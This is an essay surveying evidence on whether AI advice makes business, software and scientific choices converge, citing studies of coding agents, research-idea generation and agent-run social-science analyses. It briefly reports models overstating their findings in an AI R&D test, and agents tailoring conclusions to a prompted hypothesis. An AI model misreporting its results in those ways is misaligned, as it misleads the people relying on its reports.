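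Two restaurants could both be advised to start delivering meals and get different results. One has a spare kitchen and customers nearby, and delivery becomes half its business. The other finds that its food doesn't travel well and stops delivering after a month. Budgets, staff and owners can also change a strategy before it is carried out. Local knowledge matters most when the user left it out of the question, because the AI could not take it into account.

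In a field experiment in Kenya, Otis and colleagues (2023) gave small-business owners either a standard business guide or a GPT-4-based AI mentor on WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no difference to business performance, but owners whose businesses had been doing well benefited, while those who had been struggling did worse. These uneven results don't rule out convergence, because profits can move apart while firms become more similar in what they sell and how they operate.

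Direct evidence about what organizations choose is thin. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on March 31, 2023 and lasted about four weeks, created a natural experiment by suddenly cutting off firms' access. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that the stock market reacted about 9% more negatively to Italian firms with high exposure to generative AI than to those with low exposure, and that smaller firms suffered more. Investors evidently thought the tool was valuable, but the market reaction doesn't show whether it had made firms more alike.

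Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, used the same ban to study how many reviews consumers write. Researchers could also use the ban to test whether ChatGPT had been making marketing more uniform. If it had, advertisements by Italian firms should have become more varied during the ban relative to those of similar firms in other countries. This test would work for advertisements, which a firm can rewrite in a day, but the four-week ban was too short for most firms to change their products or structure.

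## What records of real software show

Software leaves a better record of people's choices than business strategy does, because public code shows which libraries it uses and GitHub records the date of every change. This lets researchers look for convergence in what people built. Most studies so far were designed to measure something else, such as productivity, so their results need some reinterpretation.

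### Programmers who try more libraries

The largest of these studies is *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). It covers more than 30 million commits (saved changes to a project's code) that 160,097 developers made to Python projects on GitHub between 2019 and 2024. About 100,000 of the developers were in the US, and the rest were randomly sampled from China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

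Few programmers label code that AI wrote, so the researchers had to detect it. They worked with functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. For human examples, they mainly took functions from 2018, before capable AI models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second model used the description to write a new function that did the same job. The researchers trained a program on these examples to tell AI code from human code. Given one function of each kind, the program rates the AI's function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. Using this program, the researchers estimated that AI wrote 29% of US developers' Python functions by the end of 2024.

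Daniotti and colleagues then compared each developer's output across quarters, after removing trends that affected everyone. A rise in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits and 2.7% more new combinations of libraries. Experienced developers' commits rose by 6.2%, while early-career developers used AI more but showed no significant gain.

In their first preprint (2025), Daniotti and colleagues wrote that these results contradict Doshi and Hauser's claim that AI helps individuals but reduces collective variety. Their reason was that AI users tried more combinations that were new to everyone, as well as more that were new to themselves. They dropped this argument from the published article, where they credit AI only with increasing innovation by individuals.

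The narrower claim is better supported, because both kinds of novelty can rise while a population converges. Suppose 1,000 developers are split evenly among four web frameworks. A year later, 970 use the first framework, and the other 30 each use a different combination nobody has tried before. At least 750 developers have tried something new to them, and the world has 30 new combinations, but the effective number of approaches has fallen from 4 to 1.1.

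Two details of the results are also consistent with convergence. The increase in new combinations was much the same when the researchers counted only the 5,000 most common libraries. They ran this check to rule out junk libraries, but the result also means much of the new experimentation involved well-known tools. And commits rose by more than new combinations did, so developers may have tried more libraries because they did more work.

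The study also can't establish that AI caused the experimentation, since developers starting an unfamiliar kind of project have reason both to import new libraries and to ask AI for help. The replication dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), lists the libraries each project used. Researchers could use it to check whether heavy AI users' choices were more concentrated than other developers'.

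### What coding agents add to existing projects

The data in the *Science* article end in 2024, when AI mostly suggested code and a person decided what to keep. Agents now do much more of the work on their own. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents opened over 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject.

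In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, from 1,832 GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The agents imported 3,988 distinct external libraries, which Twist and Zhang call surprisingly diverse compared with earlier tests of language models. They suggest that having more context and autonomy leads agents to use more libraries.

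Most of this variety probably comes from the existing projects, whose maintainers had already chosen their libraries. An agent that adds a page to a website built with React will import React, whatever it would have chosen for a new site. Only 345 of the pull requests (1.3%) added a new dependency, meaning a library the project didn't already list as a requirement. The 3,988 distinct libraries also come to only about two for each of the 1,832 projects.

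The 345 exceptions are closer to a free choice. They added 1,119 different libraries in 2,128 additions, but much of this variety came from a few requests that set up entire projects. A new project needs separate libraries for testing, web requests and other jobs, so the list can be long even when the choice for each job is very predictable.

In C# projects, for example, agents imported the testing library Xunit in 243 pull requests and the competing library NUnit in 48. The agents may prefer Xunit, or C# programmers may already have used it more often. Comparing these with pull requests by people in the same projects would help show which, but the study has no human comparison group.

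The 1.3% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Twist and Zhang think that human programmers add dependencies more often, and that agents may avoid adding them because they have trouble installing packages. The method may also have missed some additions, since it found them in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript requests. Twist and Zhang searched partial records of each change for certain text patterns, which they acknowledge can miss unusual cases.

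Existing code also limits what we can learn from *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026), which compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. All 50 had started using coding agents by 2026. Functions in the Java projects became less similar to one another, and those in the Python projects showed no significant change in similarity. Marchezan and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily homogenize code.

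This is evidence against the idea that AI makes all code look alike. But the study focuses on similarity within projects, and a project's code can become more varied even as the project adopts the same tools as everyone else. Long-lived projects also contain a lot of code written before AI, and the study has no comparison group of projects that didn't adopt agents.

AI probably has more influence on projects that are too new or small to be included in either study. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected AI chat logs from 1,356 open-source projects and found the heaviest use in small, young projects with little collaboration. In 632 of the 1,240 projects analyzed, the first recorded chat took place before or just as the project appeared on GitHub. An AI could have influenced the earliest choices in these projects, and a cutoff of 100 stars would exclude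 many of them. However, the sample includes only projects with saved chats, so we can't use it to estimate how many new projects start this way.

### More packages and fewer public questions

So far, people are publishing more new software libraries, though they might have less reason to if AI steered everyone to the same few. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted new packages on four registries, the sites from which programmers download libraries. On Python's registry, the number of new packages per month grew by an average of 26% a year before ChatGPT, 1% a year from December 2022 to January 2025, and 23% a year after the first preview of Claude Code. On Rust's registry, the three rates were 39%, 19% and 123%.

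The rapid growth in Rust packages fits Ronacher's expectation that agents make less common languages easier to use. Malo and colleagues caution that spam, registry policies and changes in who programs could also explain the growth. The acceleration still appears when they move the assumed starting date by a few months, but the best-fitting date differs by registry.

A larger number of packages doesn't necessarily mean that people use a wider range of them. Some of the new software deliberately imitates existing products. Projects presented as an "open source alternative" rose from 3.3 per 100,000 new GitHub projects in 2022 to 11.9 in the latest twelve months. One project, the Craft suite, started twelve applications within about a week, each modeled on a well-known product such as Photoshop or Excel. Such projects may give buyers more options, but their designs are familiar.

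Companies are also building more of their own tools. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the feature with coding agents. The overall shift looks small. Of 13,338 developers who build software in-house, only 18.6% told Stack Overflow that they were replacing a paid vendor. In US investment data, the share of software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025. However, these data value such software by developers' pay, so they would miss tools that the same staff now build faster.

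Custom tools could increase variety, because each one replaces a product that many companies would have shared. But they could also be nearly identical, like the caches that Claude Fable 5 wrote. Public records can't show whether custom tools increase variety, because most of them are private.

The biggest change in the records is on Stack Overflow, where programmers asked 112,934 new questions a month in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. AI isn't the only cause, since questions had already fallen 37% between 2017 and 2022. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had dropped about 25% relative to similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT.

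Stack Overflow also steered people toward common solutions, because readers could copy the answer with the most votes. But they could see competing answers and objections on the same page, while someone who asks an AI for code may see only one option. The loss of public questions could also disadvantage new libraries. Models learned about older libraries partly from years of public discussion, and there will be far less discussion of a library released in 2026.

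### Will people keep publishing libraries?

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) use an economic model in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* to argue that the supply of libraries could eventually shrink even if AI recommendations were perfectly varied. (Vibe coding means having an AI build software from a description.) Many maintainers give their libraries away and benefit from the attention, for example through consulting work or a paid version. If an AI agent reads the documentation on a user's behalf, the maintainer may get none of these benefits even though the library has gained a user.

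In the model, a developer pays to build a package before knowing how good it will be, then decides whether to pay a further cost to publish and maintain it. Each direct user brings the developer a fixed reward, and better packages attract more users. Developers publish only if the reward covers the cost of publishing, so the weakest published package just breaks even. Package quality follows a distribution with a few very large successes. With the values that Koren and colleagues prefer, the average published package then earns twice the cost of publishing. This gives

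number of published packages = (number of users × reward per user) / (2 × cost of publishing)

If 70% of use goes through AI and those users bring no reward, the average reward per user falls by 70%, and so does the number of published packages. AI also makes it cheaper to build software, but in the model this saving is too small to make up for the loss.

The table shows the model's results for 70% AI use, with the level before AI set to 100. In the short run, developers build with AI but users still interact with packages directly. In the long run, users also interact with packages through AI.

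| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Packages developed | 116 | 26 |
| Packages published | 100 | 30 |
| Average quality of published packages | 105 | 95 |
| Benefit to users | 105 | 64 |

Koren and colleagues calculate that if the reward per user fell by more than about 11%, developers would start fewer projects than they did without AI. They suggest that AI companies could share subscription revenue with maintainers, much as Spotify pays musicians.

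Tailwind CSS fits the mechanism well. It is Claude Code's usual choice for styling and has more downloads than ever, but its creator reports that visits to its documentation have fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue is down close to 80%.

The growth in new packages doesn't fit the model as well, because the model predicts no increase in published packages even in the short run. This may be because it holds the cost of publishing fixed, although an agent can also lower that cost by writing documentation and fixing bugs. By the formula above, a 70% fall in that cost would fully offset a 70% fall in the reward. The long run also may not have arrived yet, or many of the new packages may end up with few users and little maintenance.

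The model's most important simplification for convergence is that users choose a package first and then decide whether to use it through AI, so an agent's defaults have no influence on which packages people use. If agents in reality concentrate use on a few libraries, the range of packages in use could shrink faster than the number published.

### Language shares on GitHub

GitHub makes the boldest claim, arguing in *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* that developers come to associate certain technologies with convenience and that AI is changing which languages, frameworks and tools they pick. GitHub sells an AI coding assistant, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

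Its main evidence is TypeScript's rise to first place on GitHub in August 2025. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025* puts TypeScript at 2.63 million contributors, about 42,000 more than Python. It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports that the number of Python contributors grew by 49% over the previous year and the number of JavaScript contributors by 25%, while TypeScript grew faster than both.

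These figures show no concentration. They imply that a year earlier, TypeScript had about 1.58 million contributors, Python 1.74 million and JavaScript 1.72 million. Based on each language's share of the three combined, the effective number of languages was 3.0 in both years. If we count TypeScript and JavaScript as one language, since TypeScript is a version of JavaScript, the effective number was 1.8 in both years.

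It's FOSS also reports that nearly 80% of new projects used just six languages, but without the same figure for earlier years, we can't tell whether the range is narrowing. GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built* found that nearly half of new AI-related projects were mainly in Python, so the leading language depends on what people are building.

The timing of TypeScript's rise doesn't establish that AI caused it. Malo and colleagues note that shifts between languages on GitHub began before coding agents. AI's share of the code also varies by language in ways that are hard to explain. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) estimates that AI wrote 25% to 45% of the files in GitHub's top 1,000 projects, depending on the language. It reports the highest rates for languages with strict rules about data types, but the lowest rate was for Java, which also has such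 rules.

The language figures also date from August 2025, before most of the growth in agents' work, so they cannot show any change in language shares that agents caused in 2026. Commits and pushes (uploads of code) reached new highs in 2026, according to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), and agents' share of pull requests more than doubled within six months that year.

### Existing software and empty projects

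None of these records shows a clear loss of variety. In tests on nearly empty projects, however, Claude Code chose the same payment service more than nine times out of ten. Both results can be right, because most software is already built and its developers rarely replace its main tools.

Suppose existing projects are split evenly among four databases, while new projects are split 80, 10, 5 and 5 percent. The effective number of databases is 4 for the existing projects and 1.5 for the new ones. If new projects make up 10 percent of the total, the effective number for all projects is still 3.9, and it falls to 2.8 once they make up half. A study of all software could therefore miss a strong convergence among new projects for years.

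The evidence lacks a measurement of how concentrated choices are across new projects built with and without AI. Researchers would need to compare projects of the same kind, such as web applications that need a database, and calculate the effective number of choices for each job. They would also need to measure how much the two groups differ, because a new set of tools that AI often recommends can increase overall variety while only some people use AI.

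Projects that use coding agents are now fairly easy to identify by the instruction files written for those agents. Malo and colleagues found about 1.1 million public files named AGENTS.md and 870,000 named CLAUDE.md. Finding a fair comparison group is harder because people who use agents may build different things from people who don't, and it will get harder as fewer people work without AI.

Researchers could avoid this problem by studying changes in the agents' own defaults. Between February and July 2026, the most common choice for caching in Amplifying's tests of Claude Code changed from Redis to custom code. Researchers could check whether new projects built with Claude Code showed the same change soon after each model's release. If they did, and similar projects built with other agents kept using Redis, the model's default would be the most likely cause.

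## Research topics, methods and ideas

Journals record what scientists chose to study and how, and they go back further than GitHub. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 to compare research that uses AI with research that doesn't. The paper is mostly about AI as a research instrument. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which recognize patterns in images. A biologist who trains a network to count cells is using AI in this sense, but isn't asking it for advice.

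The study covers biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. Hao and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences to recognize AI research from a title and abstract. Experts labeled a sample by hand, and BERT's labels matched theirs fairly well, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. BERT flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

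Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.3 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. Part of the gap could arise because the study's career data count anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of involving AI, about 2% of scientists with three papers would count as AI users, but 20% of those with thirty would. The advantage in papers and citations persisted among scientists with similar early careers, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

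To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a vector and drew random batches of papers from each field. A batch's range is roughly the diameter of the region its vectors cover. The median range was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers had a narrower range in all six fields and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields.

This 4.63% is the gap between papers that use AI and papers that don't. Science as a whole has lost much less variety. When 0.75% of papers use AI, only about one random pair in 18,000 consists of two AI papers. Even if all the AI papers were identical, the average difference between papers would barely change, provided that AI papers differed from other papers as much as those differ from one another. But the share of papers that use AI has grown about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology since 1980, so AI's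 effect on science as a whole could grow too.

### Why AI research clusters

The most likely reason for the narrower range is that these methods need data. Hao and colleagues found almost no relationship between AI use and a topic's popularity, influence or funding, but topics with abundant data attracted a disproportionate amount of AI research. *AI in Science*, an economic analysis that treats AI as an aid for searching through many possible combinations, fits this explanation. It finds that the benefits of AI tools differ between data-rich biology and physics, which has few anomalies to work with.

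A scientist may choose a topic with a large dataset first, and then use AI because it suits that topic. Even if AI does draw people toward data-rich topics, it does so because it works well with large datasets. A chatbot would narrow science in a different way if it recommended the same research question to everyone, and this could happen even in fields with hardly any data.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They describe such papers as "lonely crowds" that gather around a popular topic with little interaction, which can lead people to repeat each other's work without noticing. Some of the data support a less worrying explanation. Papers that cite an AI paper cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than papers that cite a non-AI paper. Researchers may be applying the AI paper's method to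 unrelated problems, which would give them little reason to cite each other.

The comparison between AI papers and other papers is harder to interpret for the years since 2023. A chemist who asks ChatGPT which reaction to study, but doesn't mention AI in the title or abstract, counts as a non-user. If chatbot advice narrowed the topics of both groups, the gap between them might not change. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses AI use that papers don't mention. They also call their results for generative AI preliminary and say they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences.

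*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) links AI use to more novelty in how papers combine existing knowledge and in what they study. Papers that used AI also received more citations in the short and long term. The benefits depended on how researchers used AI, and were high for papers that creatively adapted it to the field. Individual papers can be more novel even if the overall range of topics narrows. For example, a hundred papers could each be novel for being the first to apply AI to some kind of medical scan, yet all be about medical scans.

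### Papers since ChatGPT

A study of more than 400,000 articles in Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, addresses chatbots more directly. Liu Xia (2026), in *AI与人* ("AI and People"), a newspaper article based on a *Nature* feature, reports that each author published more articles after ChatGPT's release, and that the articles became more similar in content and style. The story experiment found a similar pattern, in which individuals gained but the group's range of stories narrowed.

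Articles may have become more similar in content for a reason other than ChatGPT's advice: researchers in many fields started writing about ChatGPT itself. That would have made their articles more similar even if none of them had ever used it. Many researchers likewise take up the same new topic after most major discoveries.

In a University of Padua thesis, Raccuglia examined over 60,000 abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found less convergence. The abstracts had not become significantly more alike in vocabulary or overall meaning, although writing styles were changing. When language models revised existing abstracts, the new versions were more concise and used a wider range of words. A slight effect might not have shown up in the smaller sample. The comparison also starts during the pandemic, when many researchers had turned to the same subject, so later abstracts could have grown more varied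 for reasons unrelated to AI.

A change in style is also weak evidence of a change in topics. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dehghani, 2025) covers more than 880,000 texts of several kinds. When language models polished texts, they kept the core content but reduced the variation in writing complexity across texts by 21 to 50%. Scientists who use AI only to fix their English could therefore write similar-sounding papers about different discoveries.

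This limits what researchers can learn by detecting AI-written text. Kusumegi (2025) describes a typical method. The researchers took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each version used particular words. They then looked for the AI's pattern in newer abstracts. A scientist who asks AI for a research question and writes the paper alone would probably escape detection, while someone who asks only for better grammar could be flagged. Researchers studying AI's research advice need a way to find people who took an idea from AI, whoever wrote the final text.

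### What AI proposes when asked for a research idea

Experiments avoid this problem because the people running them know where each idea came from. The best-known one, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the AI's ideas as more novel, with a score of 5.64 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The human ideas may not have been the participants' best, since many came up with theirs on the spot.

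To get its best proposals, the model first wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Only about 200 (5%) were distinct, even though the prompt listed earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. Yet the same system produced ideas that experts found unusually novel.

How much this repetition matters depends on the number of users. Suppose each user gets one idea at random from 200 equally likely ones. In a laboratory of ten people, there is about a one in five chance that at least two get the same idea. Two hundred users would get about 127 different ideas between them, and 4,000 users would get at most 200. In practice the model probably gives some ideas more often than others, which would make matches more frequent. Human researchers would certainly repeat one another too, but the experiment can't show how often, because nobody asked 4,000 of them for an idea on the same topic.

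Later work cast doubt on the novelty ratings. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents for unacknowledged sources. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Reviewers who hadn't seen the original work may therefore have rated some borrowed ideas as novel.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested what happens when people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned an AI or human idea to each of 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers again rated the work without knowing where the idea came from. Between the proposal and the finished paper, scores for AI ideas, including novelty scores, fell significantly more than scores for human ideas. The AI ideas lost their lead,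 and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

These studies used models from 2024, and current models may propose ideas that hold up better. But if unusual AI ideas fail more often in practice, scientists may abandon them and return to familiar projects. Counting proposals would then overstate how many approaches scientists seriously try.

### Forty analyses of the same data

Choosing how to analyze data is closer to the work of a coding agent, which has to make dozens of decisions without asking the user. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents study whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. The human teams had all used the same data, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

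Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the whole analysis twenty times from the same prompt, with no memory of the other runs. The researchers compared the results with those of twenty randomly chosen human teams. A "model" in the table is one statistical analysis, and a team or run could include many.

| | 20 human teams | 20 Claude Code runs | 20 Codex runs |
|---|---|---|---|
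| Statistical models in total | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Typical similarity between two models | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Used the 13 countries from an earlier paper | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Used all available countries | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Tested changes in immigration flows | 10% | 60% | 40% |

Chatbots give similar answers when asked for a metaphor about time, but Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that agents given a research question did not converge on a single standard method. Across twenty runs, the models Claude Code ran were about as varied as the human teams' models, and there were three times as many of them.

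Alizadeh and colleagues write that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams. Codex did run about as many models, but by the score in the similarity row, its models were much more alike than the human teams' models. The score is the number of choices that two models share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If each model involves 17 choices, a score of 0.70 means that two models share 14 of them, and 0.45 means that they share 10 or 11.

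An agent with consistent habits can also produce analyses that look varied, because each analysis involves many small decisions. Suppose an agent makes 15 yes-or-no decisions and independently follows its default 90% of the time on each. Two runs would match on any given decision 82% of the time, but on all 15 only about 5% of the time. A test that counts identical analyses would find few, even though most of the choices are predictable. This may be why results seem more varied for a long research task than for a request to choose a database, which involves only one choice.

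The similarity score also compares individual models, while a user receives a whole run. Each run can cover more topics and still overlap with the others. All twenty Claude Code runs, for example, examined attitudes toward jobs, income differences and housing. Claude Code's main analysis normally included the number of immigrants and their rate of arrival in the same model. None of the 342 human models did this, and Codex normally kept the two measures separate. The two agents therefore had different defaults, and Claude Code's was unconventional.

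The table shows that the agents' choices varied less than the human teams' in some respects and more in others. Human teams varied more in which countries they chose, which accounted for much of the difference between their results. The agents more often tested changes in immigration flows, and their plans included checks that no human plan named. Switching agents added some variety, but the two agents' models still resembled each other (0.55) more than the human ones (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex).

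The methods differed, but the estimates were broadly consistent. Most couldn't be distinguished from zero (59% for the human teams, 77% for Claude Code and 61% for Codex). Two of the twenty Claude Code runs and three of the twenty Codex runs concluded that immigration reduces support, about the same proportion as the 8 of 72 human teams that did. Agreement is more convincing when it comes from different methods, because a mistake in one method is less likely to affect them all. Still, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction on a measure that combined several policy questions, possibly because they built it from a more uniform set of questions.

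Conclusions were much easier to change than estimates. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for defensible results that fit the hypothesis, the number of runs that supported it rose from 2 to 18 of 20, although the estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Users with opposite opinions could therefore get opposite conclusions from nearly the same estimates. These opposite conclusions would count as variety in a study of published claims, but they would add no knowledge about immigration.

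The experiment covers one question with existing data. The agents could also search the web, so they may have found alternatives in earlier analyses of the question. An agent that has to choose an experiment from scratch might be more or less predictable.

### Original discoveries and ordinary advice

In mathematics and computer science, AI has gone well beyond repeating standard approaches. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. The 3SUM assumption is that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero grows essentially with the square of the list's length. The other is that the time needed to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network grows essentially with the cube of the number of points.

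According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened. It lowers the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny, since for a list of a billion numbers the lower exponent alone saves less than 2% of the steps. But the conventional answer was that no such improvement existed, so a system that could only repeat the most common view in its training data would not have found one.

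Computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes another case in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Khanna, Putterman and Song published an algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The three authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to check, simplify and explain the result.

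AI did much worse at inventing a training method for AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could match a recent human method that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

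Epoch AI's result supports the view that AI struggles to go beyond known approaches, although the score measures how well a method works, not how unusual it is. A model could get 2% by making small changes to standard methods or by trying several strange ideas that failed. The kind of task probably matters too. A mathematician can check a proof line by line and discard every failed attempt, and so loses little by trying a strange idea. Testing a training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results, so both people and AI have more reason to stay close to what already works.

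An AI can make an original discovery and still give everyone the same advice. For example, a model could invent a new algorithm and recommend it to a million programmers, who would then all converge on the same solution. Conversely, a model could give a thousand users a thousand different methods from old textbooks.

In both computer science successes, people had also posed the problem long before AI found a new solution. This fits Hao and colleagues' concern that AI helps solve established problems more than it helps open new ones. A research community could get better at answering its questions while asking a narrower range of them.

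Published discoveries also show only the attempts that worked. To learn how varied AI's research advice is, researchers could give the same unsolved problem to many copies of a model and count the different approaches, including those that failed. If 990 of 1,000 copies began the same way and one of the other ten found a proof, the published paper would make the model's advice look far less conventional than the advice most users would get.

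## When a loss of variety harms a group's search

A group that doesn't yet know which approach works best may need more exploration than any of its members wants to do. Exploration means trying approaches whose value is still unknown instead of using the best one found so far. Whoever explores gives up the benefits of that approach, while everyone can copy a success.

Suppose 20 teams face the same problem for two rounds. The conventional approach yields 5 per round. A new approach has a 10% chance of yielding 10 and otherwise yields 2, so a team that tries one expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is 2.2 less than the conventional approach yields. A team that tries alone and succeeds can earn an extra 5 in the second round, but the 10% chance of this adds only 0.5 on average. If every team follows its own interest, nobody explores and each earns 10 in total.

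Suppose ten teams each try a different new approach in the first round. Average pay in that round falls to 3.9, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If all 20 teams then copy the best result, they earn 8.3 on average in the second round, for a total of about 12.2 instead of 10. The ten teams that explored average 11.1 and the ten that waited average 13.3, so each explorer would have preferred to let the others explore.

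| Teams that explore | Average pay if each tries a different approach | Average pay if all try the same new approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 9.4 |
| 15 | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 8.3 |

The last column shows what happens if the ten teams ask the same AI for something unconventional and all get the same suggestion. If success depends on the approach and not on the team, their chance of finding something better is 10% instead of 65%, and the group does worse than if nobody had explored.

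Exploration isn't always worthwhile. If a new approach had only a 1% chance of success, the first attempt would, on average, lose 2.9 and bring the whole group just 1. The example also assumes that a successful approach still yields 10 after everyone copies it. That is plausible for a faster database, but not for a business strategy that works only while competitors do something else.

### Why organizations explore too little

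*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) contrasts exploration with exploitation, which means refining and using what an organization already knows. The returns from exploration are less certain, take longer to arrive and often go to someone else. Practice adds to this imbalance because an organization gets better at whatever it already does, so an unfamiliar approach looks worse even if it would be superior after the same amount of practice.

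March's first model has 50 people and an organizational "code" of official beliefs. Reality has 30 features, each with a value of 1 or −1. People start with random beliefs, and the code starts with none. In each round, people adopt the code's beliefs with some probability, while the code moves toward the majority view of the people who are more accurate than it is. In the end everyone agrees with the code, whether or not it is right.

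In March's model, the organization's knowledge was greatest when its code was updated quickly from people's beliefs and people adopted the code's beliefs slowly. Only people who disagree with the code can improve it, so those who adopt its beliefs immediately can no longer contribute. An AI advisor trained on what its users publish would be in a similar position. However, nobody in March's model observes reality directly, whereas a programmer who follows bad advice may find out when the program fails.

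A mix of fast and slow learners produced more knowledge than a population in which everyone learned at the mix's average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. March points out that people have no obvious reason to learn slowly while others learn fast, which is the same problem the 20 teams have.

Convergence did the most damage when reality kept changing. When each feature had a 2% chance of flipping in any round, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to chance, because nobody disagreed with it anymore. Replacing about 10% of the people with newcomers each round prevented this. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but some of them happened to be right where the code was wrong.

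Competition can give an organization its own reason to explore. March's second model concerns contests in which only first place matters. The best of 100 ordinary rivals typically performs about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If advice raises one firm's average by half a standard deviation but halves the spread of its results, the firm would have to beat its own average by four of its own standard deviations to match that top rival. It would do better than most rivals but hardly ever come first. March expected computers to have this effect in many situations because they would improve the reliability of decisions faster than their quality. This gives a startup that hopes to dominate a market a reason to avoid the standard advice, but the reason doesn't apply to a team that just needs a working database.

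### Can researchers share too much?

Sharing results quickly can also end a search too early. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two above 0.5 test it. The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to slightly favor the old one. When the four share these results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tests the new treatment again, and more work on the old one can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have dropped only to 0.56 and run another test.

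Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers choosing between two such treatments. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results. In others, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only the results of two neighbors. The rings took longer to settle on a treatment, but they chose the better one more often. In a ring, a run of unlucky results for the better treatment reached only a few researchers, so someone usually kept testing it.

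The history of peptic ulcers is similar in some ways. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but he had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. For about two decades afterward, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that the idea was right and received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

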